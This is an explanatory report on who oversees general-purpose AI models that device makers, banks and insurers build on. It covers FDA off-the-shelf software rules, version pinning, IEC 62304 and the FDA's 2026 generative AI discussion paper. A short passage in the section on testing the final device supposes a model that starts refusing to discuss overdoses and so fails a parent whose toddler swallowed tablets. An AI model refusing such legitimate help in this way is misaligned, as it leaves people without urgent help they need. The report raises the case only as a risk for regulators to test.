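# Who oversees the general-purpose AI model that regulated industries build on

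## What is an upstream general-purpose model, and why does no sector regulator own it?

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of task, and many companies build it into their own products. A small number of companies make the strongest models. Thousands of others rent or download them, including medical device makers, banks and insurers. Those firms answer to sector regulators, public bodies that each oversee one field, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medical devices or the Financial Conduct Authority for much of British finance. These regulators wrote their rules for products and firms, but a general-purpose model usually doesn't count as a regulated product, and its maker usually holds no licence from them. Patients, borrowers and insurance claimants may therefore all depend on one model that no medical, banking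 or insurance regulator oversees.

### What makes a model general-purpose

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) quotes that definition but puts more weight on how developers train the model. Developers of older, task-specific systems start with the task. For example, a credit-scoring team gathers past loans labelled "repaid" or "defaulted" and trains a model to predict those labels. A team building a general-purpose language model instead hides words in an enormous body of text and trains the model to fill them in. This is called self-supervision because the labels come from the text itself. The model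 develops an internal representation of language that is also useful for tasks nobody trained it to do.

A firm can then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on the firm's own examples. The firm doesn't need to know how the provider built the model, and the provider doesn't need to know what the firm wants it for. This is new. Wang and colleagues point out that the developer and customer of a task-specific system often worked together and could both foresee what might go wrong.

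Few companies can afford to be providers. *Global AI Governance*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, conservatively estimates that developing a model as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, costs around $100 million.

### The supply chain

The path from model to user is a supply chain, and "upstream" means nearer its source. The model provider trains the model. A cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, runs it on its own computers and sells access. A product builder builds the model into software for a particular use, and a hospital, bank or insurer then uses that software on patients or customers. Builders and users are both downstream firms. One company may fill several of these roles. For example, some cloud hosts also train models, and a large bank may build its own tools.

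Even a modest product can involve several organisations. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits and has four participants, not counting any that provide computing. One organisation develops the language model, a second fine-tunes it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data for the fine-tuning.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 model providers and used more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. In its data, OpenAI's models reach customers through Google Cloud as well as directly, and ByteDance uses them under a Microsoft Azure licence. IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, so an IBM client could be running on OpenAI's model without any contract with OpenAI. Public documents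 leave out private deals, though, and a regulator could not use this map to work out which hospitals or banks depend on which model. The firms themselves may struggle to tell. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the parties with a stake in these chains, reports that firms dealing directly with the public often see little of what happens upstream.

How a downstream firm accesses the model greatly affects who controls it. Most of the strongest models are hosted, which means they stay on servers that the provider or a cloud company runs. The firm sends each request to those servers over the internet through an application programming interface (API) and gets an answer back. Brown (2023) notes in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, that this gives the developer a high level of control. The developer can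 block some uses and monitor others, and the customer cannot correct errors in the underlying model.

The alternative is to download the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. The firm then runs its own copy, which stays the same until the firm changes it. The provider knows much less about what happens to the model after that, and it may have no list of users to warn if it finds a defect. The provider of a hosted model can repair or introduce a fault for every customer in an afternoon. Some providers offer version pinning, which lets a customer stay on one fixed version, but only for as long as the provider keeps that version running.

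Hopkins and colleagues formalize the builder's loss of control as "dispersed control". In simplified form, a product is *p = h(m, d)*, where *m* is the provider's model, *d* is the builder's own data, and *h* is everything the builder does to combine them. If the provider replaces *m* with *m′*, the builder can still change *h*, but there may be no *h* it can achieve that makes the product behave as it did before. In that case, the builder's remaining option is to find another supplier.

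### Where a sector regulator's power comes from

A sector regulator can generally act against a company only if the company sells a product with a regulated purpose, holds a licence, or is a supplier over which a statute gives the regulator power.

Medical devices show how the first works. Under section 201(h) of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a device is an article intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, among other criteria. The definition includes components, but it still depends on intended use, meaning the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from the seller's statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. A provider that sells a model for general use, such as drafting emails and writing code, has expressed no medical intent. FDA's *Total Product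 Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisers, accordingly treats foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) as generally not intended for use as a device, while a product built on one may well be a device. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's commentary, highlights the statement in the agency's August 2026 discussion paper that the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". A provider that advertised its model for diagnosing tumours would be in a different position because it would have stated a medical intent, which most providers have an obvious reason to avoid.

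Banking and insurance supervisors work mainly through licences. They can inspect a licensed firm, restrict its business or fine it, whatever software it uses. A model provider does not take deposits or write insurance policies, so it needs no such licence, and the supervisor's demands reach it only through its licensed customers. Brown gives the example of a rule requiring lenders to test mortgage assessments for fairness. To comply, a bank might have to work with its suppliers, potentially all the way up the chain. Whether the suppliers cooperate depends on the contract. Brown adds that upstream suppliers are often larger than their customers, who may have little room to negotiate terms, and this is already true of cloud computing.

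Direct statutory power over suppliers is rarer. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier to the financial sector as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. Designation puts the supplier under direct oversight. A company that sells a model to banks comes under this oversight only if the Treasury decides that finance depends on that particular supplier, and the decision covers only finance.

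Geography weakens all three. Hacker and colleagues observe that nearly all the leading developers are in a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, and call most other countries "deployer states". A deployer state can write rules that apply to a foreign provider, but it will have much more trouble reaching that provider's staff or assets than those of a local hospital.

One could reply that the model needs no regulator of its own. Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model makes a poor target for regulation because its uses have so little in common. The same model may help to screen job applicants and write children's stories, which carry quite different risks. The uses do share technical features, such as the amount of computing that went into training the model, but rules built on such features tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Courts do not hold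 telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone. On this view, the FDA should oversee triage software and the bank supervisor should oversee lending.

That argument is persuasive for harms that arise from the use, but less so for a defect in the model itself, which every product inherits. The telephone comparison also fits a hosted model badly, because the provider keeps running the model after the sale and can change it for everyone at once. Wang and colleagues do not exempt providers either, noting that upstream companies are few, have great market power and keep the ability to control the systems they release. Brown thinks it may be more efficient to deal with some risks, such as bias, upstream when many firms use the same model.

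### Three firms and one update

A hypothetical case makes the difficulty easier to see. Three firms have built on the same hosted model.

The first sells a medical triage device. A patient types in symptoms, and the software advises going to the emergency department, booking an appointment or staying at home. The second is a bank whose staff use an assistant to draft credit memos, which set out the case for and against lending to a business. The third is an insurer with a claims tool that summarises each file and recommends paying, querying or refusing the claim. The device maker gets the model through a cloud host, the bank through a software vendor, and the insurer directly from the provider.

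The provider then replaces the version behind all three. The new version scores better on the provider's own tests, but with long inputs it drops details near the end more often than the old one did. A patient who mentions chest tightness in the last line of a rambling message gets advice to rest. A credit memo omits a breached loan condition from the final pages of the accounts. A claims summary leaves out the surgeon's letter at the back of the file.

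Each firm notices at most a few odd results. The device maker suspects its own instructions to the model, the bank blames its document scanner, and the insurer attributes them to an unusual month. Each firm's regulator can order that firm to stop using its tool. But selling the model does not by itself bring the provider under any of the three regulators' authority, so none of them can order the provider to restore the old version.

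### Five tests for any set of rules

The case suggests five questions to put to every regime that might apply.

1. **Who is legally answerable?** For ordinary products the assembler often is. Brown recalls a 1916 ruling in which New York's highest court held that Buick could not sell a car without putting its component parts through "ordinary and simple tests". The supplier of a part has more protection. Under the American component parts doctrine, as Wang and colleagues summarise it, the supplier is liable if the part was itself defective, if the integration made it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in the integration. Courts applying that doctrine need to be able to tell the part from the product. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to a blended soup rather than Lego bricks, and after fine-tuning it may be very hard to show whose contribution caused a bad answer.

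2. **What does the regulator learn about the model?** The FDA has acknowledged that device makers may find it challenging to get detailed information about a foundation model's architecture, training method and data. A regulator that relies on the device maker for its information will then know no more than the device maker does.

3. **What happens when the model changes?** Approval of a product means little if its main component can change the following week. Someone has to receive notice of the change, and someone has to test the product again. Investigators may also need the old version: Brown cites research suggesting that the most important accountability mechanism is a saved snapshot of the system as it stood when the harm occurred. With a hosted model, only the provider or its host can keep one.

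4. **Can the regulator compel the provider?** This might mean handing over documents, correcting a fault or restoring an earlier version. In Brown's analysis of access through an API, the developer is the only party able to change the model, which makes it the natural party to hold responsible, but a regulator would need the legal power to do so. In the three-firm case, the company that can fix the fault is the one company out of the regulators' reach.

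5. **Would anyone see the same fault across sectors?** Brown describes a developer's error as a single point of failure whose effects can cascade to every downstream user. The term for the result is common-cause failure: several products fail at once because they share a component. A medical regulator collects reports about devices and a bank supervisor hears from banks, so the omitted chest pain and the omitted loan condition would land on different desks.

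Governments have four broad approaches, which they can combine. They can make the downstream firm answer for the model as it would for any other part it buys. They can have the supplier file confidential information with the regulator for its customers to cite. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* raises this idea for foundation models, but leaves open whether the agency's existing legal powers cover the approaches it discusses. They can supervise the supplier directly, as the UK's regime for critical third parties allows in finance. Or they can pass a law on the model itself, with duties that apply to the provider however its customers use the model, as the EU has done in the AI Act.

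## How do medical device rules treat software the manufacturer does not control?

Medical device makers used other companies' software long before language models existed. For example, a patient monitor may run on Windows, and a scanner may use a purchased library to print its images. The FDA issued guidance on such components in 1999, replacing a 1997 document, and last revised the guidance in August 2023. It is the closest thing in American device law to instructions for the general-purpose model inside a triage app.

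### Responsibility without control

FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023) defines off-the-shelf software as a generally available component for which the manufacturer "cannot claim complete software life cycle control". Life cycle control covers every decision about the software, from specification and testing to later changes and retirement. The FDA's examples are operating systems and printer libraries, but a hosted language model also fits the definition. In a short paragraph near the end, the FDA acknowledges that off-the-shelf software may involve AI and leaves the details to later guidance.

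The FDA's principle is that a manufacturer using another developer's software "gives up software life cycle control, but still bears the responsibility" for the device's safety and effectiveness. The FDA illustrates its concern with operating systems, which are designed for offices and homes, where people tolerate errors, and include many functions that a medical device never uses, each of which could contain a fault. Both points apply at least as well to general-purpose AI models.

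The guidance is only advice. The binding rule beneath it is the FDA's quality regulation, Part 820, which governs how manufacturers design and produce devices and how they buy from suppliers. Part 820 does not apply to companies that make only components, although it encourages them to follow it. The device manufacturer must therefore make sure that purchased products meet its own specifications. Until this year, it also had to obtain, "where possible", the supplier's agreement to give notice of changes.

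On 2 February 2026 the FDA began applying a new version of the regulation, which incorporates the international quality standard ISO 13485. Under a similar clause in that standard, the manufacturer needs, where applicable, a written agreement that the supplier will give notice before making changes that could affect whether the product meets its requirements. The regulation therefore addresses unexpected updates only by telling the manufacturer to get such an agreement, which a small company renting a model on standard terms may not get.

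The FDA had said it would update the references in its off-the-shelf guidance once the new rule took effect. It reissued two other software documents that month, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) and *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026). But on 7 February the FDA website still carried the August 2023 text of the off-the-shelf guidance, and the device center's work plan, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, lists no revision. The agency may still update the references, since it can make minor updates without listing them.

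The age of the ideas matters more than the outdated section numbers, and larger changes may be coming. The law firm Nixon Peabody's briefing *For 2026, FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* (2026) reports that in January Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, counted 27 guidances on software and digital health and promised to cut the number by at least half. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 include final guidance on AI-enabled devices and draft guidance on generative AI.

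### How much the manufacturer has to show

A manufacturer files a premarket submission with the FDA before selling most devices that carry any real risk. How much software documentation it should include depends on the harm a fault could cause. The Enhanced documentation level applies if a fault in any software function could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury. The manufacturer has to assess that risk before taking any safeguards into account. Every other device gets the Basic level. *FDA updates off-the-shelf software guidance to reflect least burdensome approach*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes the guidance's 2023 revision as an attempt to reduce the burden on manufacturers.

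The FDA puts a phone-based tool that helps assess mild concussion at the Basic level. It puts software that screens retinal images for disease at the Enhanced level because a false result could lead to serious harm. The triage device also belongs at the Enhanced level, because telling someone who is having a heart attack to stay at home is dangerous.

The comparison between the retinal product and the triage device is limited because their bought-in software does different jobs. In the retinal product, the manufacturer's AI algorithm reads the images, and the off-the-shelf parts that the FDA names, the cloud platform and the operating systems, keep the computers running. In the triage device, the bought-in component does the medical work and the manufacturer supplies the app around it.

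At both levels the manufacturer describes the component, assesses its risks, and provides test plans and results. The Enhanced level adds two demands:

- assurance that the supplier's development methods are appropriate and sufficient for the component's use in this particular device, which may involve reviewing the supplier's design and testing records;
- proof that the manufacturer has some way to keep the component performing, maintained and supported if the supplier changes it or stops supporting it.

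At the Basic level the manufacturer keeps this information in its own files, and the FDA may ask for more.

A language model's provider has records of how it trained and tested the model, but much of that is commercially secret. Suppliers can choose to send confidential records directly to the FDA in a device master file. But the provider didn't develop the model to a medical specification, so even with full access to the records, the triage tool's maker might still have to argue that general methods are good enough for a medical purpose.

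The FDA warns that a component may not be appropriate for the device if the manufacturer cannot get the assurance and the risk left after safeguards is unacceptable. Because both conditions must hold, a company may use a model whose training it knows almost nothing about, provided that the rest of the product makes the risk acceptable. For example, the triage maker could add a fixed rule that sends anyone who mentions chest pain to the emergency department, regardless of the model's output.

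Innolitics describes a product from UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as having a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. Sources differ on whether it counts as generative AI. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that was "generative AI-enabled". The fixed protocol may explain the difference, but neither account confirms this.

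Such safeguards can miss symptoms that patients describe in their own words. A rule that looks for "chest pain" will miss a patient who writes that an elephant is sitting on them. The manufacturer can add more rules, but each one takes over more of the work the manufacturer rented a language model to do.

### The triage device answers six questions

The FDA asks six questions about each off-the-shelf component. Suppose the triage device uses a hosted model and always receives the provider's current version.

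"What is it?" calls for the component's name, manufacturer, version, release date and patch number, as well as its limitations and the reasons for choosing it. The triage maker can easily give the name and manufacturer, but the version is harder because the one it tested in March may not be the one patients use in June. It can use its own test results to explain why it chose the model. For limitations, it has to rely mainly on what the provider publishes, which was not written with triage in mind.

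The question about computer specifications covers the processor, memory, operating system, drivers and patches on which the maker will validate the component. This list suits a hospital workstation, but the provider of a hosted model can reconfigure its servers without telling the customer. Small differences in how the servers carry out the arithmetic can produce different wording for an identical message. The triage maker can still specify the phones that the app supports, the standing instructions it sends with each message, the settings and the maximum length of a conversation.

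Hosted software has an advantage on the FDA's questions about what the user must do. The agency asks who installs and configures the component, what training users need, and how the device prevents people from running unapproved software such as games. Because the app selects the model, a patient cannot install the wrong one. But the model already contains unapproved functions. A patient might ask the triage app to interpret a blood test or adjust an insulin dose, and the model may well answer. Innolitics advises device makers to constrain inputs and outputs so that people cannot use a cleared device as a general chatbot like ChatGPT.

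The maker can also explain what the component does, which here is to generate follow-up questions and recommend one of three courses of action. The FDA also wants a complete description of every link to outside software. That would include the connection to the provider, any cloud host in between and any search tool the model can use. The maker can draw a full diagram if its suppliers disclose their own suppliers, but they may not.

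The triage maker can answer much of "How do you know it works?" without seeing inside the model. It can collect patient messages, have clinicians decide on the right advice for each, and measure how often the finished product gives that advice. But the FDA recommends testing with the exact version the device will use, and validating each version separately if the device can run on several. It also wants a current list of known defects. For conventional software, this might be a page of numbered bugs, each with the conditions that trigger it. A model provider may publish test scores and broad warnings about invented facts, but it could easily leave out the tendency to lose details near the end of a long message because nobody has noticed it.

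Each new version of an outside component makes validation harder. The FDA accepts that "black-box" testing, which examines outputs without access to the internal workings, can support some claims about a component. But it recommends a full regression test when a new component is added, because the component brings unknown logic into the product. This means repeating earlier tests across the whole system to check that everything still works. Engineers can narrow down the risk from an ordinary patch by identifying which functions it changed. Retraining a language model can change its response to any message, so engineers have no small set of affected functions to examine.

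Suppose the new version gives dangerous advice on one in every 200 long messages, and the triage maker's test set contains 100 long messages. If the errors are independent, there is about a 61% chance (0.995^100) that the test finds none. The maker would need roughly 600 long messages for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If the test set consists mostly of short, tidy messages, the new version may pass with a better score than the old one.

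The last question is how to keep track of the component. Ideally, the device checks at start-up that every piece of software has the correct title, version and configuration. If any of these is wrong, it warns the operator and shuts down to a safe state. A hosted service may return a version label that the app can check, and in 2023 OpenAI began returning a code that changes when it alters the system behind a model. Both rely on the provider to report its own changes.

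In October 2024, Innolitics proposed a nightly performance test to the FDA as a partial remedy, to detect unannounced changes by a cloud provider. The test would catch a large drop in accuracy by the next morning, but it would be much weaker against a rare failure, for the reason above. By then, patients would also have used the new version for up to a day.

### Fixing the version

Version pinning and downloaded weights both improve these answers, but they don't solve the same problems.

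| What the FDA wants to know | Hosted model, pinned version | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | A label that the provider controls | A file that the maker holds and can identify exactly |
| Computer specifications | The provider's servers remain largely hidden | The maker chooses and records them |
| Known defects | Experience with the version accumulates, if the provider shares it | Experience accumulates, but the provider may not know whom to warn |
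| Regression testing | Before a planned move to another version | When the maker changes the model or the software around it |
| Start-up check | Compare the version label | Check the file itself |
| End of support | The provider can switch the version off | The copy keeps working, but repairs may stop |

The device can check a downloaded file by calculating a checksum, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anyone has altered the file. That matches the FDA's start-up check quite closely.

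Innolitics' *Foundation Models (LLM, LAM, LVM, LxM) and FDA Clearance* (2024) describes how the consultancy asked the FDA for early feedback on Contrast Llama, a proposed product that would identify the body region in a CT scan and whether the patient had received a contrast agent. The product used a downloaded copy of Meta's Llama 2 with frozen weights, running locally with no internet connection. The team set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to zero and packaged all the software together so that the same configuration would go from testing into use. Innolitics advises others to do the same because, in its experience, the FDA prefers strict version control. Innolitics sells this kind of advice, but the preference it reports is consistent with the guidance.

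Controlling the model's version did not establish that the product worked. Innolitics proposed to test it on 200 scans from four institutions, which the FDA judged too few for a product meant to handle scans from any manufacturer's machine. The agency also found it unclear what clinical problem the product solved. Downloaded weights also don't show how the provider trained the model, so having them does not meet the demand for assurance about development methods.

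Pinning a software version works only for a limited time. The FDA warns that an off-the-shelf component on sale today may be unavailable in two years, and wants manufacturers to plan for its retirement. Hosted models can disappear sooner. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in November 2022, announced its retirement in July 2023 and shut it down in January 2024, about fourteen months after release. A device maker with six months' notice would have to choose a replacement, adapt the product, repeat the tests and possibly go back to the FDA.

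### When a new version needs a new submission

Many devices reach the American market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A manufacturer needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to its intended use. The same test applies whether or not the device contains off-the-shelf software. The FDA looks at the device's intended use, the function of the software, and how far the manufacturer has reduced the software's risks.

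The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes breaks the decision into steps. A manufacturer generally needs no new submission for a change that only strengthens cybersecurity, or that only returns the device to its cleared specification. It probably does need one in any of these cases:

- the change introduces or alters a risk of significant harm that existing safeguards don't control;
- the change requires a new or modified safeguard against such harm;
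- the change could significantly affect clinical functionality or performance tied to the intended use.

The manufacturer makes the first judgement and documents its reasons if it decides not to file.

Moving the triage device to a new model could easily meet the third condition, because the model largely determines the advice. This is true even if the new model scores better on average, since a significant effect can be an improvement. If the maker had to file for every new version, it might spend much of its time on submissions. The FDA can approve some changes in advance, but only if the maker can describe them.

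Timing is the harder problem, because the regulation covers a device that is "about to be" significantly changed in its design or components, and the manufacturer may not know that a change is coming. If the triage tool uses an unpinned hosted model, the provider may change the model days before the manufacturer learns of it from a complaint. By then the modified device has been advising patients, and the company responsible for it never decided to modify it. According to Innolitics, the FDA asks for comments on changes initiated by the model developer in its August 2026 discussion paper.

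I think that makes an unpinned general-purpose model very hard to defend in a high-risk device under the current rules.

### Software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304, the main international standard for medical device software, has a category called "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. It covers generally available software that was not developed for use in medical devices, and older software without adequate development records. A general-purpose model fits the first description and, to the device maker, often resembles the second.

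The standard dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. A manufacturer must identify each SOUP component by title, manufacturer and a unique designation such as a version number. For software that could contribute to injury, it must also specify what the component has to do and what hardware and software the component needs. The manufacturer has to consider how a failure in the component might lead to harm, and plan how to handle upgrades, fixes and obsolescence.

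This overlaps heavily with the FDA's six questions, but IEC 62304 puts less weight on the supplier's methods. It allows for the possibility that the component's history is unknown and concentrates on containing the consequences, which is more workable when the training process is secret. The standard is weaker on defects. If a SOUP failure could contribute to a hazardous situation, the manufacturer must evaluate any anomaly list the supplier publishes for that version. The manufacturer has little to evaluate if the model provider doesn't publish one.

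Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the company that places a device on the market is responsible for the whole product, and there is no separate regime for bought-in software. The company must develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of the development life cycle, risk management and validation, and it commonly uses the standard IEC 62304 to show this. Its quality system must also cover how it selects and controls suppliers. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation designated by a member state, called a notified body, checks the manufacturer's work.

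European law reaches somewhat further up the supply chain than Part 820. Notified bodies can include suppliers' premises in their audits where appropriate, and national authorities can inspect suppliers as part of market surveillance. An inspector might therefore be able to examine how a model provider records its updates. But these powers apply to the supplier only in connection with another company's device. They do not make the model itself a device or give the inspector general authority over its development. Much of what an inspector would want to see may also be outside Europe, in California.

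The European rules on changes, like the American ones, assume that the manufacturer knows about them in advance. A manufacturer has to tell its notified body about plans for substantial changes, and it cannot do this when another company plans the change without telling it.

### Where device law stops

All of these duties depend on the product being a medical device. In 2016 the US Congress removed some clinical decision-support software from the legal definition. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), both by law firms, set out the conditions. Software qualifies only if it meets all four:

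1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

The fourth condition is hard to apply to a language model. The model can explain its advice fluently and cite a clinical guideline, and a doctor can check whether the guideline supports the advice. But the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A seller can argue that the doctor needs only the medical reasons. That seems fair when the software displays the whole patient record beside its recommendation, but much less fair when it has summarised a hundred-page record and left something out.

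The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026. It will now ease enforcement for some software that gives a clinician a single recommended diagnosis or treatment (National Law Review, 2026). In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call it unusual for the FDA to make such changes without seeking public comment. They add that neither this guidance nor a companion document on low-risk wellness products specifically mentions AI, although Makary presented both as a way to promote AI innovation.

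The triage device remains under device law because it advises patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) states that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. If the company instead sold the tool to doctors and displayed its reasons and sources, the product might fall outside device law, even though the model and its fault would be the same. The rationale is that a doctor can catch the error. This is plausible if the doctor reads the patient's original message, but less so if the doctor has forty messages to get through in a morning.

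Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work. In 2024 the glucose-sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature that offers wellness recommendations, and said the feature needed no premarket submission. Some mental health products can instead use TEMPO, an FDA pilot that allows participants to collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent.

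General chatbots have no stated medical purpose, so they fall outside the FDA's remit, but people use them for health anyway. MedTech Dive cites a study in *JMIR Mental Health* in which nearly a quarter of language model users reported using one for their mental health. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. A patient who finds the triage app too slow can paste the same rambling message into a general chatbot, which may run the same model, but no manufacturer will have answered the six questions about the reply.

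## How could the FDA assess a device built on another company's foundation model?

Under the FDA's off-the-shelf guidance, a manufacturer has to vouch for a model that it can't inspect and whose updates it doesn't control. The agency has spent two years looking for an approach that suits generative AI better. Its fullest attempt, the August 2026 discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, raises two ideas, neither of which is in force. The finished product could be examined somewhat as doctors are, and the model's developer could send the FDA confidential information that the manufacturer never sees.

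### Two meetings and thirty pages

The FDA first took the problem to its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that held its first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024. The members discussed how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale, manage their risks and monitor them afterwards. They did not settle who should be responsible for the devices. RAPS reported that some members named the manufacturers or the health systems that deploy the devices, and that some questioned whether the FDA should be involved, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Peter Elkin, who chairs biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, thought local governance probably mattered more than national governance. A hospital can check whether a tool suits its own patients, but it is even further removed from the foundation model than the device maker is.

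After the meeting, AdvaMed, the device makers' lobby group, argued that the FDA already had the tools it needed, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

The committee met again on 6 November 2025 to discuss mental health products. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI of some kind, none of them for mental health. The agency noted in its briefing for the meeting, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), that foundation models may fall outside the definition of a device and that developers intend them to change quickly.

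The discussion paper followed on 18 August 2026, with 26 questions for the public. The FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance and says it proposes no change in policy. It isn't a proposed rule either, so it sets no requirements for manufacturers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but didn't issue the main guidance until years later. The wait may be shorter this time, because the FDA plans to issue draft guidance in fiscal 2027.

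The comment period closed on 19 October. There were more than 500 responses, according to *GenAI*, a RAPS news report. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

### Why the FDA would test the device and not the model

The FDA's central choice is what to evaluate. According to the paper, as quoted by Innolitics, the target is the final device as users will encounter it, "and not the foundation model standing alone".

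It makes sense to test the finished device because a model's behaviour in a product depends on the instructions the maker gives it, the documents it can search, the filters on its answers and the people reading them. One triage app might send every patient with chest pain to hospital whatever the model writes, while another app on the same model might pass on the model's answer unchanged. A score for the model alone would be the same for both. The maker can also test the finished device without seeing inside the model, and the FDA doesn't have to claim authority over a model developer that sells no medical device.

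But the provider would still control some of what the FDA tests. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a foundation model may influence when the product refuses to answer, what content it allows and how it formats its output. Suppose the provider tightens its policy on self-harm, and the model starts declining to discuss overdoses. The triage app would then refuse to help a parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets. Even if the app had passed every test before the change, those results would not cover its new behavior.

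Testing device by device also leaves findings about the model spread across companies. If ten manufacturers build on one model, each tests it separately, and a weakness that one of them finds may stay within that company.

### Where a device falls on the risk grid

How much testing a device needs would depend on what it does and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. The FDA divides what a device does into four levels. At the lowest, the software gives information, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease, without directing anyone to act. At the higher levels, it directs an action, acts while a clinician supervises, or acts entirely on its own. The FDA's scale for harm runs from limited to severe.

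Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash therefore ranks low on the grid, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only displays text in both cases. Among fully autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The triage device directs action and the harm could be severe, so it would face heavy demands. Its maker couldn't avoid them by adding "talk to your doctor", because the FDA says such a disclaimer may not make the advice any less directive. A harmless start to the conversation wouldn't be enough either. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the agency's concern that a chat may begin with general information and become more directive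 with each turn. If the device sent everyone to hospital, the FDA would count the needless escalation as a harm because it causes anxiety, wastes resources and gradually leads patients to ignore the device.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, which weighs the probability of harm against its severity. Lenz treats independence as a proxy for probability, because more independence means fewer people check the output. That seems right but incomplete, because the grid would put a model that loses the end of a long message at the same point as one that doesn't, even though the first is more likely to cause harm.

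Covington also points out that the grid does not help a developer decide whether its software is a device. Nor has the FDA said how much evidence it would require for each region of the grid, or how the regions relate to the existing legal classes of device.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) is one of the more useful responses because the business federation's members include both device makers and foundation model providers. The Chamber supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples, so that different reviewers would rate the same product the same way. It also warns that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design products around the cutoffs instead of the risks. The Chamber objects to treating a product as riskier merely because patients use it, and would instead consider the whole path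 from the output to the clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. This test is no more lenient for the triage device, because nobody reviews its advice before the patient follows it.

### An exam for software

A patient can type anything into a triage app, so no manufacturer can test every input. The FDA points out that doctors can't be tested on every possible patient either. Examiners test their knowledge and judgement on a selection of cases, watch them at work and keep checking later. The agency's version, which it calls a competency-based approach, has two stages before a device is sold.

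The first stage, benchmarking, tests the device on large sets of cases outside patient care. Innolitics lists ten elements, and a manufacturer would use those that fit the device's purpose and risk. The tests on the right are examples for the hypothetical triage device.

| Benchmarking element | A possible test of the triage device |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Signs of a heart attack emerge slowly over six messages |
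| Staying within scope | A patient pleads with the device to adjust an insulin dose |
| Knowing when to defer | The patient's question is one on which experts disagree |
| Clinical knowledge | The symptoms come from two medicines that interact |
| Gathering information | The patient writes only "I feel odd" |
| Handling quantities | The patient reports an impossible body temperature |
| Communication | The patient has trouble reading |
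| Robustness | The same symptoms arrive reworded, reordered or in a very long chat |
| Performance across groups | Speakers of different dialects describe the same pain |
| Taking actions safely | The device can book appointments and is about to cancel one |

The robustness element is directly relevant to the fault in the three-firm case, because the FDA lists long conversations among the things to test. A good benchmark with enough long messages could catch a model that drops the last line of a message. A device can also fail the scope element by refusing reasonable questions.

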